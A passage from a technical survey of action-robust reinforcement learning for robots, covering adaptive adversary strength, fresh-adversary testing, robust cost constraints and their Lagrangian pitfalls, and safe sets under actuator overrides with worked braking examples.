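The robust policy, trained at ε = 0.2, keeps 87 per cent of its normal return at ε = 0.1 but only 25 per cent at ε = 0.2, so the robot evidently does not walk well at the full training strength.

The search makes training slower. A million steps on Walker2d took 5.41 hours with OA-TD3 and 1.87 with TD3. OA-TD3 needed only about half the steps to match TD3's normal return, so reaching that return took 2.7 hours.

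### Adapting the strength during training

All of these methods fix the adversary's strength in advance. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, showed that this strength is hard to choose. They trained NR policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random. An α of 0.2 markedly lowered normal performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah. An α of 0.01 preserved it but gave little protection when the robot's mass changed. Between these values, performance mostly fell as α rose, though not steadily, so finding a good value took many training runs.

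Their method, adaptive adversarial perturbation (A2P), starts at α = 0.1 and adjusts it from the distance d between the two proposed actions. With d̄ as a running average of past distances, the rule is

α ← α + c · sign(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|)

where c sets the step size. A2P's training curves stayed close to those of ordinary SAC, while SAC with a fixed α fell below them. Its policies also did better than both on most simulated bodies with altered mass and friction.

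The reason for this success is less clear. Liu, Kuang and Wang say that an adversary whose action is close to the agent's should be weakened, but the formula raises α in that case. The rule also contains no measure of performance, so it can't account for cases where a distant action may be harmless or a close one disastrous.

The paper's sensitivity table provides no evidence that adapting α helped. The running average follows d̄ ← βd̄ + (1 − β)d and starts at 0. With β = 1 it stays at 0, so α can only fall, and the adversary fades out. This setting still scored 2972 on Hopper, against 3043 for the best β, with standard deviations around 500. The table's attack column doesn't provide evidence either, because those attacks altered the robot's observations rather than its actions.

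Newer work ties the adversary's strength to the return. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) first train a policy on a fixed set of recorded data from healthy robots. This policy cannot learn to compensate for faults, because the data contain none and the training method keeps it close to the recorded actions. They then drop that restriction and continue training in simulation, where perturbations change the executed torques with probability q. Each perturbation multiplies the torque of joint i by 1 + δᵢ, so δᵢ = −0.4 represents a motor with h = 0.6. This scaling resembles a real fault far more than the free choice of an NR adversary does.

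They compared a q that rises on a fixed schedule with one that follows a running average of the policy's performance. The fixed schedule hurt performance under normal conditions, and the adaptive one hurt it less. Policies were most robust when the perturbations in training matched those in the test. An evolutionary search finds the perturbations in advance by attacking the policy learned from the recorded data, which saves a great deal of computation. But the set of perturbations stays the same while the policy changes, so the final policy may have weaknesses that none of them expose.

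Ayabe and colleagues also store the commanded action in the buffer, whereas AR-DDPG stores the executed one. Their critic therefore learns the value of a command under the faults that were common when the data were collected, and old data become misleading as q changes. A critic trained on executed actions learns the effect of a torque regardless of how it was chosen.

Using a single α for the whole run may be the problem. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An agent on open ground can recover from a strong push, but the same push on the bridge ends the run. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an adversary strong enough to be useful elsewhere makes the task impossible. Tessler and colleagues had mentioned that α could depend on the state but did not pursue the idea.

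Schott and colleagues limit each attack by what it leaves the agent. Write κ for the share of return to protect. (They call it α.) An attack is allowed in a state only if the best policy adapted to it can still earn at least

worst-case return + κ × (normal return − worst-case return)

If the normal return is 10, the strongest attack leaves 2 and κ is 0.3, the attack has to leave at least 4.4. In the neural-network version, a critic that takes the size of the attack as an extra input estimates the return for each size, and the program uses these estimates to choose the size. In a small grid world, ordinary robust planning did not approach the goal, while planning with κ = 0.3 reached it. With neural networks, intermediate values of κ gave policies that stayed robust over a wide range of attack sizes without losing normal performance. These policies also did better than those trained with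 a fixed or randomly drawn attack size.

The method still depends on a sensible upper limit on the attack's strength. If the strongest attack can remove all reward everywhere, every option keeps the same share κ of its normal value, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. The agent may then learn to recover from pushes on the bridge, but it never learns to take a safer route.

### Failure signs and the fresh-adversary test

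A weak adversary makes a fragile policy look robust. The scores of ordinary TD3 on Walker2d, with the same limit of 0.2 on every attack, show by how much:

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 3953 |
| Uniform random error | 3925 |
| Error of full size in random directions | 3581 |
| Error that minimises an ordinary critic | 1938 |
| Error that minimises a newly trained Q_adv | 740 |

A tester who tried only uniform noise would report a loss of less than 1 per cent, although the true loss is at least 81 per cent. During training, one can compare the adversary with random noise of the same strength. If the noise does as much damage, the adversary has learned nothing and probably needs more updates or a better critic.

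A policy that scores higher with the adversary than without it may have learned to rely on patterns in that adversary's actions. Tan and colleagues trained two groups of robust landers, and both scored slightly higher under attack, though the differences were well within the spread of the results.

If the adversary is too strong, the return usually stays low from the start. Testing the policy with the adversary switched off helps to find the cause. If the return is still low, the policy never learned the task, and a lower α or more actor updates may help. This happened on HalfCheetah, where the return was 1461, compared with 9745 for ordinary TD3. If the return recovers, the policy can do the task but not under that much interference. Perhaps no policy could, for example when α reaches 0.5 and the adversary can cancel the policy's action on every motor.

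Even after these checks, the finished policy still needs to be tested against an adversary trained specifically against it. The tester freezes the policy's weights, then trains the adversary with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the negative of the agent's reward. The perturbation model, the order of moves and the clipping rule should match those of the intended guarantee. If the problem is small enough to solve with a table, the tester can also compare the adversary's result with the exact worst case.

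A policy should be tested against at least one newly trained adversary, and that adversary should use a different method from the defence. Nie and colleagues attacked OA-TD3 with a critic trained by the same equation and the same kind of search as the defence, so the same error could affect both. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives an idea of the computation a thorough test takes. It studied errors in observations, but the procedure also applies to actions. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers from three families, each with different settings, which took about 1,382 processor-hours, or roughly a day on 64 cores. Earlier work had used between 30 and 216 attackers.

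WocaR-RL, one of the methods tested, resembles OA-PI in that it trains a worst-case critic without collecting attacked runs. On HalfCheetah it scored 5,666 in normal operation, but the best attackers from the three families reduced its score to 401, 51 and −89. Another policy scored 4,681 against one family and 3,728 against another, so a tester who used only the first family would have overstated the policy's worst case by about a quarter. Each attack gives only an upper limit on the return a policy guarantees. Papers should therefore report the lowest return that any attacker achieved, along with the number and types of attackers used.

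## Adding a limit on expected cost

AR-DDPG, OA-TD3 and similar methods protect a policy's reward but put no limit on cost. A robot trained this way may stay upright under every override by running one motor far above the torque it can sustain. Its return would be high, even against a freshly trained adversary, until the motor windings burned out. To prevent this, a designer needs a cost budget that holds under perturbation.

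### The constrained problem

Write R(π, π̄) and C(π, π̄) for the expected discounted reward and cost when the agent follows π and the adversary follows π̄. The constrained action-robust problem is then

maximise over π: min over π̄ of R(π, π̄)

subject to: max over π̄ of C(π, π̄) ≤ d₀

Each line has its own search over π̄, because the adversary that reduces reward the most may not be the one that causes the highest cost. A policy that satisfies the second line is robustly feasible. Cost, like reward, depends on the executed action. The formulation is the same for PR-MDPs and NR-MDPs.

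The models of Tessler and colleagues have no cost limit. The limit comes from work on robust constrained MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. Russel and colleagues formulated this problem in 2020, and Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues applied it to continuous control the same year in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Their method runs several simulators with different physical parameters for one step from the current state, and takes the worst reward value and the worst cost value among them. Bossens objects in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the number of simulators has to stay small, for example four, which limits the protection. Overrides and blends also define uncertainty sets, so a designer can use these methods for action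 robustness, though their problems carry over.

Some tasks need a worst case in only the objective or only the constraint. *Stochastic Control with Distributionally Robust Constraints for Cyber-Physical Systems Vulnerable to Attacks* (2023) optimises ordinary expected performance and makes only the constraint worst-case. For a robot, this would mean walking as well as possible on healthy motors while guaranteeing that overrides cannot overheat them. The reverse is to optimise worst-case reward and limit the cost for normal operation only, which suits a cost such as energy, where an occasional excess does no damage.

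### Budgets that no policy can meet

In a PR-MDP the adversary acts on a fraction α of the steps, whatever the agent does. Take a problem with a single state, in which some action costs 1 per step. The adversary can choose that action at every override, so even an agent that never incurs any cost itself faces a worst-case discounted cost of

α / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every policy has an expected cost of at least α/(1 − γ) = 10. If the budget d₀ is 5, every policy exceeds it, so training can't help. The largest α that this budget allows is d₀(1 − γ) = 0.05.

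In an NR-MDP, the floor depends on how cost varies with the executed action. Suppose a motor rated at 30 N·m overheats above 12 N·m, which is 0.4 of full torque, and each step above that limit costs 1. A PR override can run the motor at full torque, so the floor at α = 0.1 is still 10. If an NR agent commands 0 at the same α, the motor produces at most 0.1 of full torque, so the cost is 0. The floor stays at 0 up to α = 0.4. Above that, the adversary can push any fixed command over the limit on every step, and the cost rises to 100.

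In a problem with several states, one can compute the floor before training by ignoring reward and finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. For a PR-MDP the equation is

V_C(s) = (1 − α) min over a of Q_C(s, a) + α max over b of Q_C(s, b)

where Q_C is the total future cost after an executed action. This is the action-robust Bellman equation with cost as a negative reward, so value iteration solves it. If V_C at the starting state exceeds d₀, the designer has to raise the budget, lower α or change the machine. A drive that physically cuts torque off at 12 N·m, for example, also limits what an override can do. When the state space is too large for a table, a neural network trained on cost alone gives only a rough indication, since its failure to find a cheap policy doesn't prove that none exists.

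Meeting several budgets at once is harder than meeting one. A designer who limits torque, joint speed and foot force cannot solve the equation separately for each, because a policy that meets one budget may break another. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether any policy meets several worst-case budgets is NP-hard, even when the uncertain transitions can vary independently for each state and action. Their proof does not cover the more specific sets of transitions that overrides produce.

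### Different worst cases for reward and cost

Suppose a machine with one state has three actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Surge | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent should always work, since this gives the highest reward at no cost. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the outcome depends on the adversary's choice as follows:

| Override | Discounted reward | Discounted cost |
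|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 | 0 |
| Surge | 95 | 10 |

An adversary that minimises reward always stops the machine, which incurs no cost. A tester who recorded cost during this attack would report 0, although the worst-case cost is 10.

One shortcut is to train a single adversary to minimise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier that weights cost in the agent's objective. Stopping then scores 0 and surging scores 0.5 − λ, so the adversary ignores cost and chooses stopping when λ is below 0.5, and chooses surging when λ is above 0.5.

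Suppose the designer sets a budget of 5, which no policy can meet here. If λ starts at 0.2, the adversary stops the machine, the measured cost is 0, and λ falls to 0 because the measured cost is below the budget. Training then ends with a policy that appears safe. If λ starts at 1, the adversary surges, the measured cost is 10, and λ grows without bound. The starting value of λ therefore determines whether the designer discovers that the problem has no solution.

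The shortcut can also fail when the budget is achievable. Suppose we lower α to 0.04, which reduces the floor to 4, and add a fourth action, sprint, with reward 1.2 and cost 1. The agent should now sprint as often as the budget allows. If it sprints on a fraction p of the steps it controls, the worst-case cost is 4 + 96p, so the budget of 5 allows p = 1/96. With a single adversary, λ settles near 0.2, where sprinting and working are equally good for the agent. At that value the adversary does best to stop the machine, so λ responds only to the agent's own cost. The agent therefore sprints on 5 of every 96 steps it controls, and the worst-case cost is 9.

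The optimal policy in this example is random and sprints on about 1 per cent of steps. Without a cost limit, a PR-MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, but a budget removes that guarantee. The deterministic actor in AR-DDPG would have to never sprint, leaving part of the budget unused. This loses only 0.2 of a reward of 96.2 here, but the loss could be larger if the two gaits were very different.

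### Tests of the single adversary

Bossens used the single adversary in a robust constrained MDP. His algorithm, Adversarial RCPG, trains a network to set the next-state probabilities, within a fixed distance of the estimated ones, so as to minimise reward minus λ times cost. He compared it with methods that recompute the worst case directly for reward, for cost or for the combination, and with a constrained method that has no adversary. He tested them on an inventory problem and two navigation tasks on a 5 by 5 grid. The score is the reward minus 500 times any cost above the budget, averaged over 20 training runs and a range of altered dynamics.

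| Worst case computed for | Inventory | Navigation 1 | Navigation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −3,843 | −4,826 | −276 |
| Cost | −7,812 | −200 | −31 |
| Reward minus λ × cost | 32 | −191 | −317 |
| Reward minus λ × cost, with a learned adversary | −3,059 | −77 | −48 |
| Nothing | −3,977 | −134 | −259 |

The navigation columns come from tests that varied the chance of a move succeeding. In Navigation 1, protecting reward alone produced policies that exceeded a budget of 3 by roughly 9, although the results varied greatly between runs. Protecting cost alone gave exactly −200 every time, because the agent kept within the budget but never reached the goal. In Navigation 2, where avoiding costly cells is harder than finding the goal, protecting cost alone did best.

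The single adversary does better in this table than the three-action example would suggest. This may be because Bossens started λ at 1 for navigation and 50 for inventory, so the adversary was rewarded for raising cost from the start of training. Training in Navigation 1 was also much smoother with the learned adversary than with the methods that recompute the worst case. According to Bossens, those methods struggled there because they learned paths that avoid the costly cells but come no closer to the goal.

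### Why the Lagrangian argument breaks

In an ordinary constrained MDP, replacing the cost limit with a penalty λ per unit of cost is safe because the total reward R and the total cost C come from the same model. R − λC is the return of a single MDP with reward r − λc. Both totals are linear in the visitation frequencies, which are the discounted shares of time the policy spends on each state and action. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, so a standard minimax theorem gives strong duality, and the best λ gives the value of the constrained problem.

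When reward and cost have separate worst cases, they come from different models, so their difference is not the return of any single MDP. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) show in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the set of visitation frequencies may also not be convex when each policy faces its own worst model. The usual proof of strong duality then no longer applies, though strong duality may still hold.

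*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) settles that question with a two-state example. One can think of the states as production, which earns 1 per step, and maintenance, which earns nothing. The constraint sets a minimum for discounted time in maintenance. In production, the agent can stay or request maintenance, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The machine always returns to production from maintenance. The worst case for reward is that requests succeed often, while the worst case for the constraint is that they succeed rarely.

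The paper's numerical example has γ = 0.5 and a required minimum of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. With a minimum of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a best guaranteed reward of 1.727, while the Lagrangian method gives 1.755. No policy that uses the same action probabilities throughout can achieve 1.755. The agent can achieve it by choosing at random before each run, so that it requests maintenance at every opportunity in 45 per cent of runs and never in the rest. The average then meets the constraint, but more than half of the runs have no maintenance.

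The gap disappears if the success probability is known exactly. It also disappears if requests always succeed and the uncertainty comes from overrides with probability α, because the best guaranteed reward is then a concave function of the required minimum. The example therefore proves that robust constrained MDPs can have a duality gap, but not that PR-MDPs can.

A duality gap is also a separate problem from the single adversary's failure to account for cost. The machine with the sprint action has no duality gap, and if λ responds to the cost under a dedicated cost adversary, the average share of sprinting is the correct 1 in 96. The simplest way to fix a Lagrangian method is therefore to give cost its own adversary and critic.

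That repair leaves a difficulty with gradients. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two models, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. From a certain poor policy, any small change that improves the objective worsens the constraint by at least as much, when weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier. The two gradients cancel and the policy stops improving, although a much better one exists further away. Such a problem exists for every discount factor γ, and the poor policy's Lagrangian score is worse than the best by at least 3γ / (16(1 − γ)), or about 18.6 at γ = 0.99.

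### Searching for the highest reachable reward

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues avoid adding the two gradients by putting the problem in epigraph form, which treats reward as another constraint. In the notation for reward and cost used here, the designer picks a reward target y and computes

Δ(y) = min over π of max{ y − worst-case reward of π, worst-case cost of π − d₀ }

The first term in the braces is how far the policy falls short of the target, and the second is how far it exceeds the budget. If Δ(y) is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The highest such y is the solution to the constrained problem.

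Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, has two loops:

1. The outer loop tries a target halfway between the highest one known to be reachable and the lowest one known to be out of reach.
2. The inner loop looks for the policy that minimises the larger of the two terms. At each update, it follows the gradient of whichever term is currently larger.
3. Depending on the sign of the result, the outer loop raises or lowers the target and repeats.

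For the machine with the sprint action at α = 0.04 and a budget of 5, a target of 90 is reachable because always working guarantees 96 at a cost of 4. A target of 100 is not reachable. The best compromise is to sprint on about 4 per cent of the agent's steps, which still falls 3.2 short of the target and exceeds the budget by 3.2. The search converges to a target of 96.2. Ten halvings narrow the initial range of 0 to 120 to a width of about 0.12.

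The reformulation is correct, but an erratum withdraws the 2024 paper's guarantee for the inner loop. The paper had claimed that the inner problem has no poor local minima, so EpiRC-PGS always finds a nearly optimal policy. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and two models. At γ = 0.9, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change to it raises that cost, though another policy achieves 0.1. Gradient steps that start from the poor policy stay close to it. The researchers also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard in general, so no other algorithm is likely to restore the guarantee without further assumptions.

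One of their sufficient conditions for avoiding poor local minima holds for a PR-MDP with a single objective. It requires one worst-case model to give every action at least as high a future cost as any other worst-case model does. Under overrides, the worst action in a state is the same whatever the agent commands, so all worst-case models give the same future costs. Gradient descent can therefore find the cost floor of a small PR-MDP if runs can start in any state. This guarantee no longer holds when the inner loop has to trade off cost against a reward target.

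The experiments in the 2024 paper do not depend on the faulty proof. They used small, randomly generated problems with five constraints each, with results averaged over ten seeds. EpiRC-PGS quickly found a policy that met the constraints at a low objective cost in all three settings. The Lagrangian method and a version of it that averages past policies each failed to find a feasible policy in at least one of the robust settings. A designer can reasonably try the epigraph form, but should start the inner loop from several policies.

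Ma and colleagues also avoid the Lagrangian, with a simpler method called RRPO. It estimates the worst-case reward and each worst-case cost separately. If a constraint fails by more than a small tolerance, the next update improves only that constraint. If all the constraints hold, the method records the current reward as a new minimum and continues from there. On a 4 by 6 grid, RRPO learned a longer path that avoids obstacles when the floor is slippery, while a version without robustness took the shortest path.

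RRPO's error falls as 1/√T over T updates, but only down to a level proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. For overrides, the width is at most α, so the guarantee weakens as the adversary gets stronger. The first version of the paper left out this remaining error, as a reader pointed out during review.

### Penalising only the excess

RHC-UCRL, the algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues, keeps a single adversary and changes what it minimises. With a cost budget in place of their minimum for a safety score, the objective is

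max over π, min over π̄ of [ R(π, π̄) − λ · max(0, C(π, π̄) − d₀) ]

They call this a rectified penalty. It applies only to cost above the budget, and λ is a large, fixed number instead of a multiplier adjusted during the computation.

In the three-action example with α = 0.1 and λ = 30, surging incurs no penalty if the budget is 20. The adversary therefore minimizes reward by stopping the machine, and the objective is 90, the true worst-case reward. If the budget is 5, surging exceeds it by 5 and lowers the objective to 95 − 150 = −55. The adversary therefore maximizes cost by surging, which exposes the violation. With this budget, it surges for any λ above 1.

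Bounding how far a policy can exceed the budget helps to choose λ. Suppose total reward cannot exceed 100 and some robustly feasible policy guarantees 90. A policy that exceeds the budget by e in the worst case scores at most 100 − λe, so it can beat the feasible policy only if e is below 10/λ, which is a third of a unit at λ = 30. A larger λ tightens this limit but makes the objective steeper near the budget, which makes gradient methods harder to use. The penalty depends on the total expected cost of a run, so one cannot divide it among the steps and apply the ordinary Bellman equation.

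The theory covers T episodes of H steps with initially unknown dynamics. Leaving out constants, Ganguly and colleagues bound both total regret and total violation by

β^H · C^H · H^1.5 · √(TΓ)

Here β scales the error bars of the learned model, Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C is the same constant that made the regret bound extremely large for long tasks. Average regret and violation per episode go to zero if β^H √Γ grows more slowly than √T. The constant in the regret bound also depends on λ, which can grow with T in the proof, so average regret may fall more slowly than the formula suggests.

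The violation total counts only excesses, so a cautious episode cannot offset a dangerous one. However, it measures each policy against the adversary that the algorithm plays in that episode, whereas the regret compares policies under their worst adversaries. A low violation total therefore doesn't establish that any of the policies is robustly feasible.

Ganguly and colleagues compared a neural-network approximation of RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm with an adversary but no cost limit, on two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. The cost limit probably helped with the task, because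 an episode ends if the cart strays too far.

In Pendulum, the agent must keep a pendulum upright, and each step with its height below 0.7 incurs a cost of 1. Here the cost limit did reduce reward. RH-UCRL earned more reward, but its cost stayed above the limit throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit.

These results are limited evidence for actuator faults. The adversary directly changed the speeds of the cart and pole in one task and the pendulum's angle and speed in the other, rather than overriding or blending the commanded action. No motor could change a pendulum's angle instantly. The comparison also includes no other method with a cost limit, such as a Lagrangian method with separate adversaries, so it shows the benefit of having a limit more than that of the rectified penalty.

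Work on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with an explicit adversary in the dynamics dates back to at least 2023, although Ganguly and colleagues believe theirs is the first. Bossens (2023) trained such an adversary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) set out a theory of constrained games between a controller and a disturbance. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported zero violations on classic control tasks under learned worst-case disturbances. The last two papers are game-based and use safe sets, which handle constraints at every step, instead of a budget for expected cost. Ganguly and colleagues' narrower claim to the first bounds on both regret and violation in this setting appears to hold.

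### Testing the cost limit

A finished policy needs two separate attacks, one by an adversary that minimises reward and one by an adversary that maximises cost. The second attack follows the fresh-adversary test, with cost as the adversary's reward. In a PR-MDP, the cost critic learns from the target

c + γ[ (1 − α) Q_C(s′, a′) + α max over b of Q_C(s′, b) ]

where a′ is the policy's next action. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train a similar network for attacks on a robot's observations. It estimates the highest future cost over all the actions that a corrupted observation could provoke. (Their training formula as printed takes the minimum over those actions, which would estimate the mildest attack.)

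The test report should give the lowest reward and the highest cost that any attack achieved, even though they come from different attacks. Averaging over the two adversaries would hide both worst cases. When tests add up cost without discounting, as they often do, the discounted budget needs converting. Bossens multiplies the budget by the number of steps divided by the sum of the steps' discount weights. For an episode of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, this factor is about 10, so a discounted budget of 5 becomes 50.

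The number of test episodes limits how low a violation rate the test can establish. Suppose a policy completes 300 independent episodes under the cost adversary and stays within budget in every one. If the true violation rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

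Rare failures can also distort the estimate of expected cost. If one episode in 500 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have none, the expected cost is 2, but there is a 55 per cent chance that 300 episodes will include no failure and give an estimate of 0. To guard against this, the tester needs more episodes or a known ceiling on the cost per episode. With a ceiling of 100, violations in 1 per cent of episodes can add at most 1 to the expected cost.

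## Constraints that must hold at every step

A cost budget limits only the average cost over many runs, so a robot can meet it and still crash in some of them. A budget of zero would forbid collisions, because costs are never negative and so no other run could offset a crash. But training methods designed for budgets don't reliably reach zero. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, set the permitted cost to zero for three such methods and tested the resulting policies under attack. On Hopper, the average cost per episode was 0.97 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and 0.40 for SAC with one. The third method kept the cost at zero there, but its reward was less than half that of their own method.

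To satisfy a limit at every step, a controller also has to avoid states from which it can't prevent a later violation. For example, a vehicle heading for a wall at full speed from half a metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time.

### The robust safe set

Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to the wall in metres, with negative values for a violation. The robust safe set contains every state from which some policy keeps g at or above zero forever under every allowed disturbance. Control theorists also call this set the maximal robust invariant set or the viability kernel. It is usually smaller than the set of states where g is at or above zero.

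The safety value V_g(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if the controller and the adversary both play as well as they can. When the next state s′ depends only on the state and the two actions, the safety value satisfies

V_g(s) = min{ g(s), max over a, min over b of V_g(s′) }

The robust safe set consists of the states with V_g(s) ≥ 0. Unlike an ordinary Bellman equation, the equation for V_g has no sum, so a large margin later cannot make up for a violation now.

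The adversary moves second here, and randomising doesn't help the controller. Randomising can raise an average reward, but a constraint that must always hold has to hold for every action the controller might draw. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* defines the safety value as the worst value over all trajectories that random policies could produce, and proves that deterministic policies are enough.

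The equation has many solutions. If g is never below −5, for instance, setting V_g to −5 everywhere satisfies it. Starting from V_g = g and applying the equation repeatedly leads to the right answer in a finite problem, but a neural network needs an update that converges from any start. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version:

V_g(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a, min over b of V_g(s′) }

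The discounted safety value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, but a smaller γ can label a state as safe even when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the margin is 1 m, then drops to −0.1 m and stays there. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is already positive ten steps before the violation, or 0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second. At γ = 0.9999, it is positive only when the violation is at least 19 seconds away.

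### Stopping before a wall

A vehicle drives towards a wall at 4 m/s. Its motor can accelerate or brake it at up to 4 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, and the safety value is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

| Condition | Worst-case braking | Stopping distance | Safety value 3 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no disturbance | 4 m/s² | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
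| NR adversary, α = 0.1 | 3.2 m/s² | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Half the brake torque lost | 2 m/s² | 4.0 m | −1.0 m |

In the NR-MDP, the agent commands full braking and the adversary commands full drive, which leaves 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of full braking. If the actuator could only brake, the most the adversary could do is release the brake. The vehicle would then decelerate at 3.6 m/s² and stop in 2.2 m.

A designer who plans for α = 0.1 would consider 3 m a safe distance. With only half its brake torque, a vehicle that starts braking 3 m from the wall hits it at 2 m/s. By the earlier rule for partial loss, covering h = 0.5 requires α = 0.25, which gives the 4 m needed to stop. The controller must also allow for the time between decisions, since braking one step late at 50 steps a second adds 8 cm to the stopping distance.

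### Why overrides allow no such guarantee

In a PR-MDP with the same α, the vehicle has no safe distance, because the adversary takes over k times in a row with probability α^k, which is small for large k but never zero. From 4 m away, twelve consecutive overrides at full drive make a collision unavoidable. At α = 0.1, any given twelve steps are all overrides with probability 10⁻¹². From further away, more consecutive overrides are needed.

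At 50 steps a second, ten minutes contain 30,000 steps. The expected number of runs of five or more overrides is

30,000 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.27

where the factor 0.9 is the chance that the step before the run was not an override. The chance of at least one such run in ten minutes is about 24 per cent, and an eight-hour shift has 13 on average. Five overrides last only a tenth of a second, but at 4 m/s they use up 0.84 m of the distance the vehicle needs for stopping.

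Scattered overrides matter even more. If the vehicle commands full braking and every override commands full drive, the average deceleration is 3.2 m/s², the same as in the NR-MDP. The stopping distance therefore averages about 2.5 m, but it varies. If braking starts 2.5 m from the wall, the NR vehicle is certain to stop in time, but the PR vehicle hits the wall in nearly half of all attempts. If braking starts at 3 m, the PR vehicle still hits it in roughly 6 per cent of attempts.

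A constraint is certain to hold at every step only if overrides alone can never violate it. Rao and colleagues count an action as safe only if the next state stays in the safe set with probability 1 under every disturbance. In a PR-MDP, any allowed action may replace the command, so all of them would have to pass this test. The robust safe set is then the largest set that no sequence of actions can leave. It is the same for every α above zero and does not depend on the agent's policy. Training therefore cannot enlarge it, although a torque cut-off or a mechanical stop can.

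### What a designer can promise instead

For a PR-MDP, the designer can bound the probability of a violation over a stated time. Let p_n(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within n steps that the agent can guarantee. It is 1 if s already violates the constraint. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0 and

p_n(s) = (1 − α) min over a of E[ p_{n−1}(s′) ] + α max over b of E[ p_{n−1}(s′) ]

This is the action-robust Bellman equation again, with a violation as the only cost and the run ending there.

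The stated time is an essential part of the guarantee. Even a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 per ten-minute run adds up to about a 70 per cent chance of at least one violation over 250 eight-hour shifts, which contain 12,000 such runs.

An expected-cost budget can also bound the probability of any violation. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, that probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps it to at most 1 per cent. The budget is stricter than necessary, because one long violation can use as much of it as many short ones. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how discounting weakens this bound. For a ten-second episode of 500 steps at γ = 0.99, its formula multiplies the permitted probability by about 30, so a nominal 1 per cent becomes about 30 per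 cent.

They trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk while keeping its base above 0.67 m, its tilt within limits and its centre of pressure between its feet. Using the probability of a violation directly as the constraint tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal is sparse, so they used a smoothed cost per step instead. The policy violated the constraints far less often than ordinary PPO, but the training runs did not meet the theory's requirements on the number of samples and step sizes. The disturbances were also random, so the result does not bound what an adversary could do.

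A cap on the total disturbance can restore a hard guarantee. In the braking example, suppose a watchdog circuit limits the adversary to three steps during a stop. Even if the adversary uses them immediately, they take away only 0.49 m, so 2.5 m is enough again. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) builds a controller on this idea. The method computes the least total effort with which a disturbance could cause a failure while the robot follows a fixed fallback policy. While this effort stays above a chosen budget D, the robot may pursue its task. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, and it stays safe as long as the disturbance's total effort is below D.

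This suits short, strong shocks better than a per-step limit, which would let the adversary push at full strength all the time. It does not suit a permanently weak brake, because that fault disturbs the vehicle every time the vehicle slows down.

### Learning the safe set

A table of safety values is too large for a robot with many joints, so Li and colleagues train a neural-network critic on the discounted recursion. They train one network to choose actions that raise the critic's value and another to choose disturbances that lower it. A separate task policy then maximises reward, with a Lagrange multiplier to restrict it to actions whose critic value is zero or higher.

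The method was tested on a point mass whose true safe set has a formula. Position and velocity must each stay between −2 and 2, the control force can be as large as 1, and the disturbance force can be as large as 0.5. At a speed of 1, the mass needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without the disturbance and up to 1.0 with it. The learned boundaries of the safe set matched the true ones well both with and without the disturbance.

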